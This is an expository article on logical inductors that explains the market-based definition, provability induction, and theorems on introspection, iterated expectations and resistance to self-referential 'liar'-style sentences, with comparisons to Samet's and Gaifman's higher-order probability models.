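# What logical inductors believe about their own beliefs: introspection, self-reference and trust in later estimates

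## How a logical inductor forms beliefs, and how a sentence can mention them

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined the notion in *Logical Induction* (2016), proved that such algorithms exist and derived many properties from the definition. The sentences may be about prime numbers or the output of a computer program. Since a logical inductor is itself a computer program, they may also be about the probabilities it assigns, today or on a later day. In this sense the algorithm has beliefs about its own beliefs, where "belief" means only the probability it gives to a sentence.

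The definition of a logical inductor addresses uncertainty that only computation could remove. A person may know exactly how to compute the digits of π and still have no idea whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty, in contrast to empirical uncertainty, such as ignorance of how a coin landed. Standard probability theory does not allow for it, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because a mathematical truth follows from anything, so a reasoner who keeps to the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

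### A market in sentences

The definition is modeled on a stock market. For every sentence φ there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On each day n the inductor publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and it must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. The price of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the inductor's probability for φ on that day, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A "day" is one round of computation, and later rounds may take longer.

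A deductive process runs in the background. It is a slow theorem prover that keeps a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The interesting prices are those that become accurate well before the proofs arrive, since it would be easy to wait for the list and copy it.

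A trader is a betting strategy. Each day it produces orders to buy or sell shares, in amounts that depend on the prices up to and including that day's. The amounts must vary continuously with those prices so that stable prices exist. An order to buy three shares of φ at 40 cents and sell two of ψ at 30 cents costs 60 cents net. The traders that matter are those for which a program can write down the orders for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³.

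Suppose that a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and that a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 20, the trader has by then put $10 at risk. Each share is now certainly worth $1, so the trader is $10 ahead and gains another 50 cents every day, reaching $500 on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploiting the market. They value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects the logical connectives ("and", "or", "not") and agrees with everything listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above.

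Valuing shares this way also counts profits on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the disjunction is on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader who could keep repeating this purchase forever would exploit the market without any opinion about which sentence is true.

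Under the logical induction criterion, a market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The criterion derives from the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, according to which a rational person's odds should never allow a bookmaker to construct a set of bets on which that person is certain to lose money. This demand is too strong for any limited reasoner, since a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner has missed can construct such bets. The criterion weakens the demand by considering only strategies that a fast program can generate and by allowing the reasoner a limited loss to each of them.

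Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process there is a computable market that meets the definition of a logical inductor. Their algorithm goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders, gives each a range of budgets, and merges them into one large trader in which those further down the list carry less weight. On day n it searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any assignment of truth values. The merged trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar. The search uses brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm as a theoretical account of reasoning that is computable but impractical.

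### How the market learns a list of theorems

Most results about logical inductors concern sequences of sentences, with one sentence for each day. A sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is efficiently computable if some program can write down its nth sentence in time polynomial in n. The sentences themselves can still be hard to decide. For example, let prg be a very slow program that in fact always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let φₙ be the sentence "prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". Each φₙ is quick to write, but proving it may require running prg to the end, which could take longer than any computer will last.

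The results also use asymptotic equality. Two sequences xₙ and yₙ are asymptotically equal, written xₙ ≈ₙ yₙ, if their difference tends to zero as n grows. For example, the sequence 0.7 + 1/n is asymptotically equal to the constant 0.7, although the two differ on every day n. The one-sided version, xₙ ≳ₙ yₙ, means that any amount by which xₙ falls short of yₙ tends to zero.

One more tool is needed, because a trader whose orders vary continuously with prices cannot follow a rule like "buy if the price is below 0.95, otherwise do nothing". It uses a soft threshold instead, a weight that climbs from 0 to 1 across a narrow band of width δ. For the condition x > y the weight is

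- 0 if x ≤ y,
- (x − y)/δ if y < x ≤ y + δ,
- 1 if x > y + δ.

With y = 0.7 and δ = 0.02, a price of 0.70 gets weight 0, a price of 0.71 gets ½, and any price of 0.72 or more gets 1. The weight is always 0 when the condition fails. The version for x < y is the mirror image.

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and consider a trader that buys φₙ on day n whenever its price is below 0.95. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than a total of one share in sentences whose proofs it has not yet confirmed. Each day it buys an amount equal to the room left under that limit times a weight, which is 0 at a price of 0.95 or more and rises to 1 as the price falls to 0.90.

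Suppose φ₁₀ costs 0.94 on day 10. The weight is 0.2, so the trader buys a fifth of a share for 18.8 cents. On day 11 the price of φ₁₁ is 0.85 and the weight is 1, so the trader fills the remaining room by buying four fifths of a share for 68 cents. On day 12 φ₁₂ costs only 0.80, but the trader has no room left and waits. It has spent 86.8 cents, which is the most it can lose. Suppose that by day 400 the deductive process has listed both φ₁₀ and φ₁₁ and the trader has confirmed this. Its holdings are then worth $1, its profit is 13.2 cents, and it may start again.

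No run of bad luck can cost this trader more than 95 cents, because it never has more than one unproved share outstanding and never pays more than 0.95 for a share. Every share it buys must in time be worth $1, since every φₙ is a theorem, and so every share earns at least 5 cents. If the price of φₙ on day n were 0.94 or lower on infinitely many days, the trader would go on finding room and buying for ever, and its profits would pass every bound: $1 after twenty shares, $100 after two thousand. That is exploitation, and the orders take only polynomial time to compute. A logical inductor can therefore offer such prices on finitely many days only. Nothing hangs on the figure 0.95. A trader with its threshold at 0.99, or at 0.999, drives out the prices below that level in the same way, and so

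Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem provability induction. The same reasoning, with selling in place of buying, shows that the prices of an efficiently computable sequence of refutable sentences tend to 0. For prg, the inductor eventually gives each φₙ a probability near 1 by day n, however many more days the deductive process needs to finish running the program on input n. This holds even if there is no proof that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, had reason to trust the next one before he could verify it. The theorem gives no bound on how long the prices take to get close to their limits.

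Nearly all the later results about self-knowledge follow the pattern of this proof. If the prices erred by some fixed margin on infinitely many days, one could construct a polynomial-time trader that profits from each such error at limited risk. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so errors of that size can occur on only finitely many days. Some of the later proofs make this argument directly, while others use an earlier theorem that was proved this way.

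This pattern of argument shows that the price of each sentence converges to some value, its limit belief. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and make at least 20 cents on every swing. The limit is 1 for a theorem, 0 for a refutable sentence, and strictly between the two for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

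### Quantities and later days

An inductor can be uncertain about the value of a number as well as about whether a sentence is true. A logically uncertain variable is a quantity defined by a formula that, provably in the theory, exactly one number satisfies. Finding that number may take a lot of computation. One example is the output of a slow program on input 7. Another is the quantity that equals 1 if there are infinitely many twin primes and 0 if there are not. The definitions below assume the quantity lies between 0 and 1.

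The inductor's expectation of such a variable X on day n is built from prices:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

On day 4 the calculation has four terms. If the prices of "X > 0", "X > ¼", "X > ½" and "X > ¾" are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expectation is 2.4/4, or 0.6. This average lies between 0 and 1 whatever the prices. The more usual textbook method splits the range into intervals and weights each by the probability that X lies in it. That sum could exceed 1, because an inductor that has not yet learned that X has only one value may give several intervals a high probability at once.

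Any sentence has a variable of this kind that equals 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Every term in the sum is then the probability of a sentence equivalent to the original, and for an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the expectation of the variable is asymptotically equal to the probability of the sentence. A theorem about probabilities therefore usually carries over to expectations, and vice versa.

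Comparing today's prices with later ones requires a rule for choosing the later day. A deferral function f gives a later day f(n) for each day n, and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Examples are n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ. The time limit matters for a trader that bets on day n and closes the bet on day f(n), because it must identify day f(n) when it arrives, using only the computing time available that day. A rule that chose between n + 1 and n + 2 according to the result of an exponentially long computation would not meet this limit.

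### Sentences about the inductor's own prices

A sentence of arithmetic can be about a market, even though arithmetic deals only with numbers, because numbers can serve as codes for other things. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, describes the classic use of such codes, which goes back to Kurt Gödel. If every proof has a code number, then some sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when some number codes a valid proof of φ. This turns a claim about proofs into a claim about numbers, so we can reason about it within Peano arithmetic.

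Programs receive the same treatment. A theory such as Peano arithmetic can represent every computable function: for each such function f there is a formula with two blanks, one for an input and one for an output, and for every input the theory proves that the one number fitting the second blank is the value f actually takes. The inductor's prices are the outputs of a program that takes a day and the code of a sentence. So there is a formula that pins down the price of φ on day n, and the sentence

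"Pₙ(φ) > 0.7"

is short for "any number that fits the formula for the price of φ on day n is greater than 0.7". The price is itself a logically uncertain variable, and the inductor can have an expectation of it. For all this the framework needs no special vocabulary of belief. Work in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, often adds operators meaning "the agent knows that", whereas Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that theirs obtains statements about the reasoner from ordinary first-order logic.

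Writing the sentence does not require computing the price. It consists of the text of the program, the day and the code of φ, so a list with one such sentence for each day is efficiently computable even if the inductor is extremely slow. If the price of φ on day 100 is 0.72, then "P₁₀₀(φ) > 0.7" is true, and the theory proves it, since a proof can retrace the computation of the price step by step. Such a proof is very long, and a deductive process that lists theorems by length of proof will reach it long after day 100. On day 100 the inductor must therefore price the sentence without a proof, as it would a sentence about the digits of π, even though 0.72 is in that day's price list. It is not obvious that the inductor will get this price right.

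A sentence can also be about its own price. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, for any property of sentences that the theory can express, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves "G is true if and only if G has the property". We build G from a formula with a blank in it: "the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's own number has the property". Filling the blank with this formula's own number gives G. G is therefore about the result of a substitution, and that result is G itself. Gödel used the property "has no proof" to obtain his incompleteness theorem. For the property "has a price below 0.5 on day 10", the lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor assigns it a probability below 0.5 on day 10.

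### Two wishes for a reasoner

Garrabrant and colleagues list several criteria for good reasoning under logical uncertainty, two of which concern a reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed the first in 1962, that anyone who knows something should also know that they know it. This principle is popular among epistemic logicians, though Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that it is clearly desirable. People may know things implicitly, without knowing that they know them, and it is hard to say where the regress of knowing that one knows should stop. For a logical inductor, the principle means that sentences about its current prices should themselves be priced accurately. If the price of φₙ on day n is 0.72, then on that same day "Pₙ(φₙ) > 0.7" should cost nearly a dollar, and "Pₙ(φₙ) > 0.8" almost nothing.

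The second wish is for self-trust. Someone working on a hard problem should expect her later beliefs about it to be more accurate than her present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this wish to David Hilbert and the search around 1900 for a logic that could justify its own methods. Results by Gödel, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser in the 1930s ruled out strong forms of self-trust for systems that use only proofs. Human mathematicians still rely on their future reasoning most of the time, and fairly successfully. An inductor meets the wish to the extent that its price for φₙ today, given that its price for φₙ on day f(n) will be above 0.9, is at least about 0.9.

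## Knowing its own present probabilities

A logical inductor can be wrong about its own current probabilities. On a given day, it might assign φₙ a probability of 0.70 and also assign a probability of 0.80 to "Pₙ(φₙ) > 0.9". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such mistakes eventually disappear on any list of questions, one for each day, that a fast program can write down. They call this accuracy about one's own present probabilities "introspection". It is hard to say whether the inductor has already become accurate about a particular sentence on a particular day.

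### The introspection theorem

The theorem asks whether a price lies between two bounds. It starts from an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, a lower bound aₙ and an upper bound bₙ for each day, and a tolerance δₙ. The tolerances may be any efficiently computable sequence of positive rational numbers that tends to 0. Let ψₙ be the sentence

"aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ".

Then there is a sequence of positive errors εₙ, also tending to 0, such that on every day n:

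1. if Pₙ(φₙ) lies strictly between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ;
2. if Pₙ(φₙ) is at most aₙ − δₙ or at least bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) < εₙ.

Suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.8 on every day and the tolerance is δₙ = 1/n, which is 0.01 on day 100. The guarantee for that day depends on where the price of φ₁₀₀ falls.

| Price of φ₁₀₀ on day 100 | Price of "0.6 < P₁₀₀(φ₁₀₀) < 0.8" on day 100 |
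|---|---|
| strictly between 0.61 and 0.79 | above 1 − ε₁₀₀ |
| 0.59 or less, or 0.81 or more | below ε₁₀₀ |
| anything else | no guarantee |

If the inductor gives φ₁₀₀ a probability of 0.70, it must recognise that this is inside the interval, and if it gives 0.85, it must recognise that this is outside. A probability of 0.605 is also inside, but it exceeds the lower bound by only half the tolerance, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the inductor will recognise this. By day 1,000 the tolerance has shrunk to 0.001, and the guarantee covers a probability of 0.605 on that day.

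We choose the tolerance δₙ and can make it shrink very fast. For example, δₙ = 2⁻ⁿ is below one millionth by day 20. The errors εₙ depend on that choice and on the inductor, and the theorem gives no bound on how quickly they shrink. On early days εₙ can exceed 1, which makes the two statements trivially true.

The bounds don't have to be fixed numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues' 2017 restatement of the theorem uses bounds that a program can write down in polynomial time. The version in *Logical Induction* also allows bounds that depend continuously on the market's prices up to and including day n. For instance, aₙ may be the price of φₙ on day n−1 and bₙ may be 0.9. The sentence ψₙ is still quick to write, because it contains the formula for the earlier price instead of a numeral. If the price of φ₁₀₀ rose from 0.64 on day 99 to 0.70 on day 100, the inductor must on day 100 assign a probability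 within ε₁₀₀ of 1 to the claim that the price has risen and is below 0.9.

### Why a trader can enforce it

A trader's orders for day n can depend on that day's prices, so the trader can use the price of φₙ to decide how to bet on ψₙ. It doesn't have to run the inductor's program or wait for the long proof that settles ψₙ.

One trader buys ψₙ when the price of ψₙ is low and the price of φₙ lies in the interval. Its orders must vary continuously with prices, so it multiplies each order by a soft threshold wₙ, the smaller of two weights. One weight is for Pₙ(φₙ) > aₙ and the other is for Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ, and each rises from 0 to 1 over a band of width δₙ. On day 100, in the example above, wₙ is 0 when the price of φₙ is 0.60 or less, ½ at 0.605, and 1 from 0.61 to 0.79. It then falls back to 0 at 0.80.

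Suppose ψ₁₀₀ costs 90 cents. The trader buys a whole share of ψ₁₀₀ if φ₁₀₀ costs 0.70, half a share for 45 cents if φ₁₀₀ costs 0.605, and nothing if φ₁₀₀ costs 0.85. It cannot lose on these purchases, because it buys only when the price of φ₁₀₀ is between 0.6 and 0.8, and in that case ψ₁₀₀ is a theorem. Once the proof arrives, the whole share will be worth $1 and the half share 50 cents. A cap on unconfirmed holdings limits the trader's risk, as it did for the trader that bought underpriced theorems. If the inductor kept selling ψₙ at 90 cents on infinitely many days when the price of φₙ was safely inside the interval, this trader would exploit it.

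Garrabrant and colleagues do not build this trader in their proof. They use an extension of provability induction from single sentences to weighted combinations of sentences, where the weights may depend continuously on the day's prices. If such a combination has the same value in every consistent assignment of truth values, then its value at market prices tends to that number. The combination they need is

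wₙ × (1 − ψₙ),

in which ψₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Its value is always 0. Either the price of φₙ is inside the interval, in which case ψₙ is provable and the second factor vanishes, or it is not and the weight vanishes. So at market prices

wₙ × (1 − Pₙ(ψₙ)) ≈ₙ 0.

εₙ is defined as the left-hand side plus 1/n. When the price of φₙ lies inside both bounds by more than δₙ, the weight is 1, so Pₙ(ψₙ) = 1 − εₙ + 1/n, which is greater than 1 − εₙ. The 1/n term is there only to keep εₙ positive and the inequality strict.

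The same argument proves the second statement, with a weight that is positive only when the price of φₙ is below aₙ or above bₙ. On those days ψₙ is refutable, so a trader can safely sell it. If φ₁₀₀ costs 85 cents and ψ₁₀₀ costs 5 cents, a trader who sells a share of ψ₁₀₀ keeps the 5 cents and never has to pay out. The two statements may have different error sequences, but taking the larger error on each day gives one sequence that works for both.

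The theorem needs a tolerance because traders must be continuous. A weight that jumped from 0 to 1 at exactly 0.6 would give the theorem without a tolerance, but no trader may use one. The ramp that replaces the jump must have some width and lie entirely on the side where the bet is safe. On day 100, the buyer's ramp runs from 0.60 up to 0.61 and the seller's from 0.60 down to 0.59, so the uncovered zone around each bound is 0.02 wide.

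Within that zone the guarantee weakens gradually. At a price of 0.605 the buyer still bets with weight ½, and the proof shows that the price of ψₙ is off by less than 2εₙ. At 0.601 the weight is a tenth and the error is less than 10εₙ. At exactly 0.6 neither trader bets, and the proof doesn't constrain the price of ψₙ. A narrower ramp shrinks the zone, but it gives the traders at least as much weight at every price, so the errors that the proof constructs are at least as large on every day. Every version of the theorem needs some tolerance, because a sentence that refers to its own price can hold that price right at the bound.

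### Expected values of its own prices

One can also ask the inductor for a number, namely its expectation of its own price. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for every efficiently computable sequence of sentences

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("Pₙ(φₙ)").

The left side is the price itself, and the right side is the inductor's expectation, on the same day, of the quantity that the formula for that price defines. The price and this quantity are equal in every consistent assignment of truth values, so the difference between the two sides tends to 0 by the version of provability induction for expectations.

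The definition of expectation shows why this theorem needs no bounds or tolerance. Suppose φ₁₀₀ has a price of 0.725 on day 100. The expectation of this price is the average of the prices of the hundred sentences "P₁₀₀(φ₁₀₀) > 0", "P₁₀₀(φ₁₀₀) > 0.01" and so on up to "P₁₀₀(φ₁₀₀) > 0.99". The first 73 are true and the rest are false, so an inductor that priced them all correctly would have an expectation of 0.73. If it is instead unsure about the two sentences nearest to the actual price, and prices "P₁₀₀(φ₁₀₀) > 0.72" at 0.6 and "P₁₀₀(φ₁₀₀) > 0.73" at 0.3, its expectation is 72.9/100, or 0.729. Uncertainty this close to the actual price can make the inductor's answer to a yes-or-no question wrong, but it changes the average very little.

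The inductor's expectation of its own price can also be accurate when its beliefs about that price are not. If φₙ has price 0.5 and the inductor assigns probability 1/2 to the price being 0.2 and 1/2 to its being 0.8, its expectation is 0.5, although it gives no weight to the true price. The interval theorem rules this out in the long run, because "0.4 < Pₙ(φₙ) < 0.6" must have a price near 1 whenever φₙ has price 0.5. The interval theorem does not cover prices that equal one of the interval's bounds, but the expectation is still accurate there.

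Garrabrant and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for quantities, which they call iterated expectations. For any efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables Xₙ,

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("Eₙ(Xₙ)").

Let Xₙ be the output, between 0 and 1, of a slow program on input n. If the inductor expects this output to be 0.6, then it also expects its own current expectation to be about 0.6. The proof is the same as before. The theorem can be applied to its own result, because "Eₙ(Xₙ)" is also a logically uncertain variable that is quick to write down. So the inductor's expectation of its expectation of its expectation is also about 0.6, and likewise for any fixed number of levels. Some worry about where the regress of knowing that one knows should stop, but a logical inductor can continue it to any fixed depth, though its expectations may take longer to become accurate at deeper levels.

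### Exact introspection in logic and probability theory

Hintikka's principle must hold exactly and immediately. In the version for belief, which epistemic logicians call positive introspection, whoever believes f believes that they believe it. Negative introspection adds that whoever does not believe f believes that they do not. In *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs*, the game theorist Dov Samet (1997) proposes a corresponding axiom for beliefs that come in degrees: whoever believes f to degree p is certain of believing f to degree p. He calls it the triviality axiom because beliefs about one's own beliefs then add no information to one's beliefs about everything else.

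This axiom also yields a counterpart of negative introspection. If Jane does not believe f to degree 0.7, she believes it to some other degree, say 0.4. By the axiom, she is certain that her degree is 0.4, and therefore certain that it is not 0.7. The two halves of the introspection theorem are approximate counterparts of positive introspection, for prices inside the interval, and negative introspection, for prices outside it.

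Samet models an agent with a set of possible worlds and gives each world a probability distribution over worlds, which represents the beliefs the agent would have if that world were the actual one. The triviality axiom holds in such a model exactly when, in every world, the agent assigns probability zero to the set of worlds where her beliefs would be different. Economists and game theorists almost always assume this about the agents in their models.

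Some philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey, reject the axiom and require something weaker. They let a person be unsure how strongly she believes f, as long as her actual degree of belief is the average of the degrees she thinks she might have. Samet (2000), in *Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities*, shows that this is equivalent to requiring that an agent's estimate of her own estimate of a quantity equal her estimate of the quantity. The iterated expectations theorem has the same form, but with asymptotic rather than exact equality.

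Samet gives the example of John, who estimates his neighbour's age at 75. Suppose John thinks his estimate is equally likely to be 70 or 80, and that in either case he would be sure of it. These average to 75, so he meets the condition on estimates. John is wrong about his own estimate, yet he is certain that he knows it, because he would know it in both of the cases he considers possible. Samet proved that anyone who satisfies this weaker condition is certain of being introspective, though possibly in error. A logical inductor cannot remain in John's position. If it priced φₙ at 0.75 on infinitely many days while splitting its belief about that price between 0.70 and 0.80, it would underprice "0.72 < Pₙ(φₙ) < 0.78" on all those days, which the interval theorem rules out.

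Haim Gaifman considered a similar condition earlier, in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016, first published in 1986), which studied how the distributions attached to the worlds relate to one fixed distribution over all of them. By Samet's account, Gaifman let the condition fail in a set of worlds to which that fixed distribution gives probability zero. The inductor's exceptions are instead limited to early days, since for any given size, errors that large stop after finitely many days.

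The inductor differs most sharply from all these agents in that a program produces its beliefs. In Samet's models, the agent is certain of whatever holds in every world. If the worlds agree on mathematics, she is certain of every mathematical truth, and if her beliefs were the outputs of a program, she would know those outputs without any special axiom. But no program can give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every refutable sentence. A computable reasoner has to learn its own prices as it learns any other fact about a long computation. The inductor's introspection therefore comes without certainty, sharp boundaries or a guarantee for any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues count introspection among the criteria their algorithm meets, but they grant that people could disagree about how well it meets a criterion that it satisfies only in the limit.

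This self-knowledge also depends partly on computability. A program computes the price of φₙ, so if the bounds are computable too, the theory can prove or refute ψₙ, and the deductive process will eventually settle every bet on it. If prices were not computable, a trader might wait forever for a proof and never confirm a profit. The inductor's self-knowledge follows from the requirement that no fast trader can exploit the inductor, whereas Samet stipulates that his agents have self-knowledge. The inductor's language is also richer, because arithmetic allows sentences that refer to themselves. Samet's modal logic rules them out by building every sentence from shorter ones.

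### Prices without reasons

The theorems concern how well the inductor knows its own prices, even when those prices are inaccurate. Suppose that φ₁₀₀ is false but the inductor prices it at 0.70. To be right about its own price, it must still assign a price near 1 to "0.6 < P₁₀₀(φ₁₀₀) < 0.8".

The theorems also don't imply that a logical inductor knows why φ₁₀₀ is priced at 0.70. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, the merged traders' orders determine that price. But the introspection theorem holds for every market that meets the logical induction criterion, which depends only on the prices. Two programs could publish identical prices using entirely different methods, and the theorem would apply to both.

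Questions about the reasons for an inductor's prices can be stated in arithmetic. An example is whether, on each day n, φₙ would have had a lower price if the algorithm had left out the twelfth trader on its list. The sentence for each day compares the outputs of two programs, the inductor and a version of it without that trader. The proof of introspection does not carry over, because a trader can read the inductor's prices off the market but would have to compute the altered version's prices in polynomial time. If the answer were yes every day, the inductor would learn this by provability induction, as it would for any efficiently computable list of theorems. If the answer varied from day to day, introspection would give the inductor no better access to it than to the output of any other slow program.

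## Answering sentences that refer to their own probability

Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies, for every day n, a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a low price on that day. Call it χₙ, and suppose the theory proves that

χₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8.

Let χₙ be the sentence "the inductor's price for χₙ on day n is below 80 cents", a probabilistic version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". χₙ is false if the inductor prices it at 99 cents that day and true if the price is 1 cent, so a confident answer is always wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows.

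### Why no exact answer exists

Suppose an ideal reasoner gives the same probability to any two provably equivalent sentences and, as Samet's triviality axiom requires, is always certain of its own probabilities. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when x, the probability the reasoner gives χ, is below 0.8.

- If x is below 0.8, the reasoner is certain that it is below 0.8. This claim is equivalent to χ, so x must be 1, which is not below 0.8.
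- If x is 0.8 or more, the reasoner is certain that it is not below 0.8. Then χ gets probability 0, which is not 0.8 or more.

No value of x works, so a reasoner cannot have both properties exactly if its language contains a sentence like χ. The language of Samet's agents contains no such sentence.

A logical inductor has both properties approximately, and the price of χₙ ends up close to a bound, in the narrow zone that the interval theorem does not cover.

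### The price approaches the threshold

The theorem covers every rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. If χₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < p, then

Pₙ(χₙ) ≈ₙ p.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this paradox resistance. It concerns the price of each χₙ on day n. The price of any single χₙ later moves away from p. For example, if p = 0.8 and the inductor prices χ₁₀₀ at 0.7999 on day 100, then χ₁₀₀ is a theorem, so its price tends to 1.

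The proof rules out prices that stay too low and prices that stay too high. For low prices, let wₙ be a soft threshold for "the price of χₙ is below p", with a band of width 1/n, and consider the product

wₙ × (1 − χₙ),

which is 0 in every consistent assignment of truth values, because wₙ is positive only when the price is below p, and in that case χₙ is a theorem. The version of provability induction for weighted combinations, which also gave the introspection theorem, then yields

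wₙ × (1 − Pₙ(χₙ)) ≈ₙ 0.

Suppose p = 0.8 and the price of χₙ is below 0.75 on infinitely many days. From day 20 on, the band is no wider than 0.05, so wₙ would be 1 on those days and the product would be more than 0.25. This is impossible because the product tends to 0. The same reasoning works for any other margin in place of 0.05.

For high prices, let vₙ be the soft threshold for "the price of χₙ is above p". When vₙ is positive, χₙ is refutable, so vₙ × χₙ is 0 in every consistent assignment, and vₙ × Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 0. If the price were above 0.85 on infinitely many days, this product would exceed 0.85 on all but finitely many of those days, which is again a contradiction.

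The argument shows more than convergence. When wₙ is positive, 1 − Pₙ(χₙ) is greater than 1 − p, or 0.2 in the example, so the product can tend to 0 only if wₙ does. The price can therefore fall below p only by a fraction of the band's width that tends to 0, and the same holds for prices above p. The band can also be much narrower than 1/n, because the argument works for any positive width that a fast program can write down. If the width is 2⁻ⁿ, then from some day on the price of χₙ must lie within 2⁻ⁿ of the threshold. As with the earlier theorems, there is no bound on how late that day may be.

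For large n, the inductor has accurate beliefs about this price to within a very small margin, but it is unsure which side of 0.8 the price is on. It gives a probability near 1 to "0.79 < Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.81", because the price is well inside these bounds. It gives "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8" a probability of about 0.8, because that sentence is equivalent to χₙ.

### Finding a stable price

If traders' orders did not have to vary continuously with prices, χₙ would make the definition of a logical inductor impossible to satisfy. Suppose a trader could buy one share of χₙ whenever the price is below 80 cents and sell one share whenever it is 80 cents or more. It would buy only when χₙ is true, making more than 20 cents, and sell only when χₙ is false, making at least 80 cents. With a cap on its unconfirmed holdings, this trader would exploit every possible market.

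A second trader's demand falls gradually as the price rises. It buys a full share at 0.795 or below and sells a full share at 0.805 or above. Between those prices, its order falls linearly and is zero at 0.80. The table compares the two traders' profits once a proof has settled χₙ.

| Price of χₙ | χₙ is | Sharp trader | Gradual trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.790 | true | buys 1 share, gains 21 cents | buys 1 share, gains 21 cents |
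| 0.799 | true | buys 1 share, gains 20.1 cents | buys 0.2 shares, gains about 4 cents |
| 0.800 | false | sells 1 share, gains 80 cents | does not trade |
| 0.801 | false | sells 1 share, gains 80.1 cents | sells 0.2 shares, gains about 16 cents |
| 0.810 | false | sells 1 share, gains 81 cents | sells 1 share, gains 81 cents |

At a price of 0.80, the gradual trader holds no position, so it gains nothing even though the price is far from the truth value of χₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reading continuity as a limit on precision, since traders have access to the prices but a sufficiently small change in a price barely affects their trades.

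A real market contains many traders, who bet on many sentences at once, and an order for one sentence may depend on the prices of all the others. To show that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment rule. Take the proposed price of each sentence, add the number of shares that the merged trader would buy at the proposed prices (or subtract the number it would sell), and cut the result off at 0 and 1. A fixed point is a list of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. For each sentence there are then three possibilities:

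- the trader places no order;
- the trader buys at a price of exactly $1;
- the trader sells at a price of exactly $0.

It cannot profit from any of these, whatever turns out to be true.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists, because every continuous function from a finite-dimensional cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. The cube here has one dimension for each sentence on which the trader bets, and the adjustment rule is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. The gradual trader's rule leaves a price of 0.80 unchanged. The sharp trader's rule leaves no price unchanged, because it moves every price below 0.80 to 1 and every other price to 0.

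The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the fixed point. Applying the rule repeatedly would fail even for the gradual trader, because a price of 0.797 goes to 1, then keeps alternating between 0 and 1. The algorithm instead tries finite lists of rational prices by brute force until it finds one that keeps the merged trader's possible gain within the day's limit of 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

If the gradual trader were the only one in the market, the limit on day 10 would be about a tenth of a cent, and the acceptable prices for χ₁₀ would run from about 0.799976 to 0.800006. Four fifths of this range lies below 0.80, because a buyer at this price can gain only about 20 cents a share while a seller can gain about 80, so the limit allows a purchase four times as large as a sale. A price picked uniformly at random from the range would make χ₁₀ true 80% of the time. The algorithm does not pick prices this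 way, so how often such sentences are true needs a separate argument.

### How often the sentences are true

Suppose that in the long run 90% of the sentences χₙ were true. A trader could then buy a share of χₙ every day for about 80 cents and receive 90 cents on average. If only 70% were true, a trader could profit by selling shares. We would therefore expect 80% of the sentences to be true in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in a weak sense.

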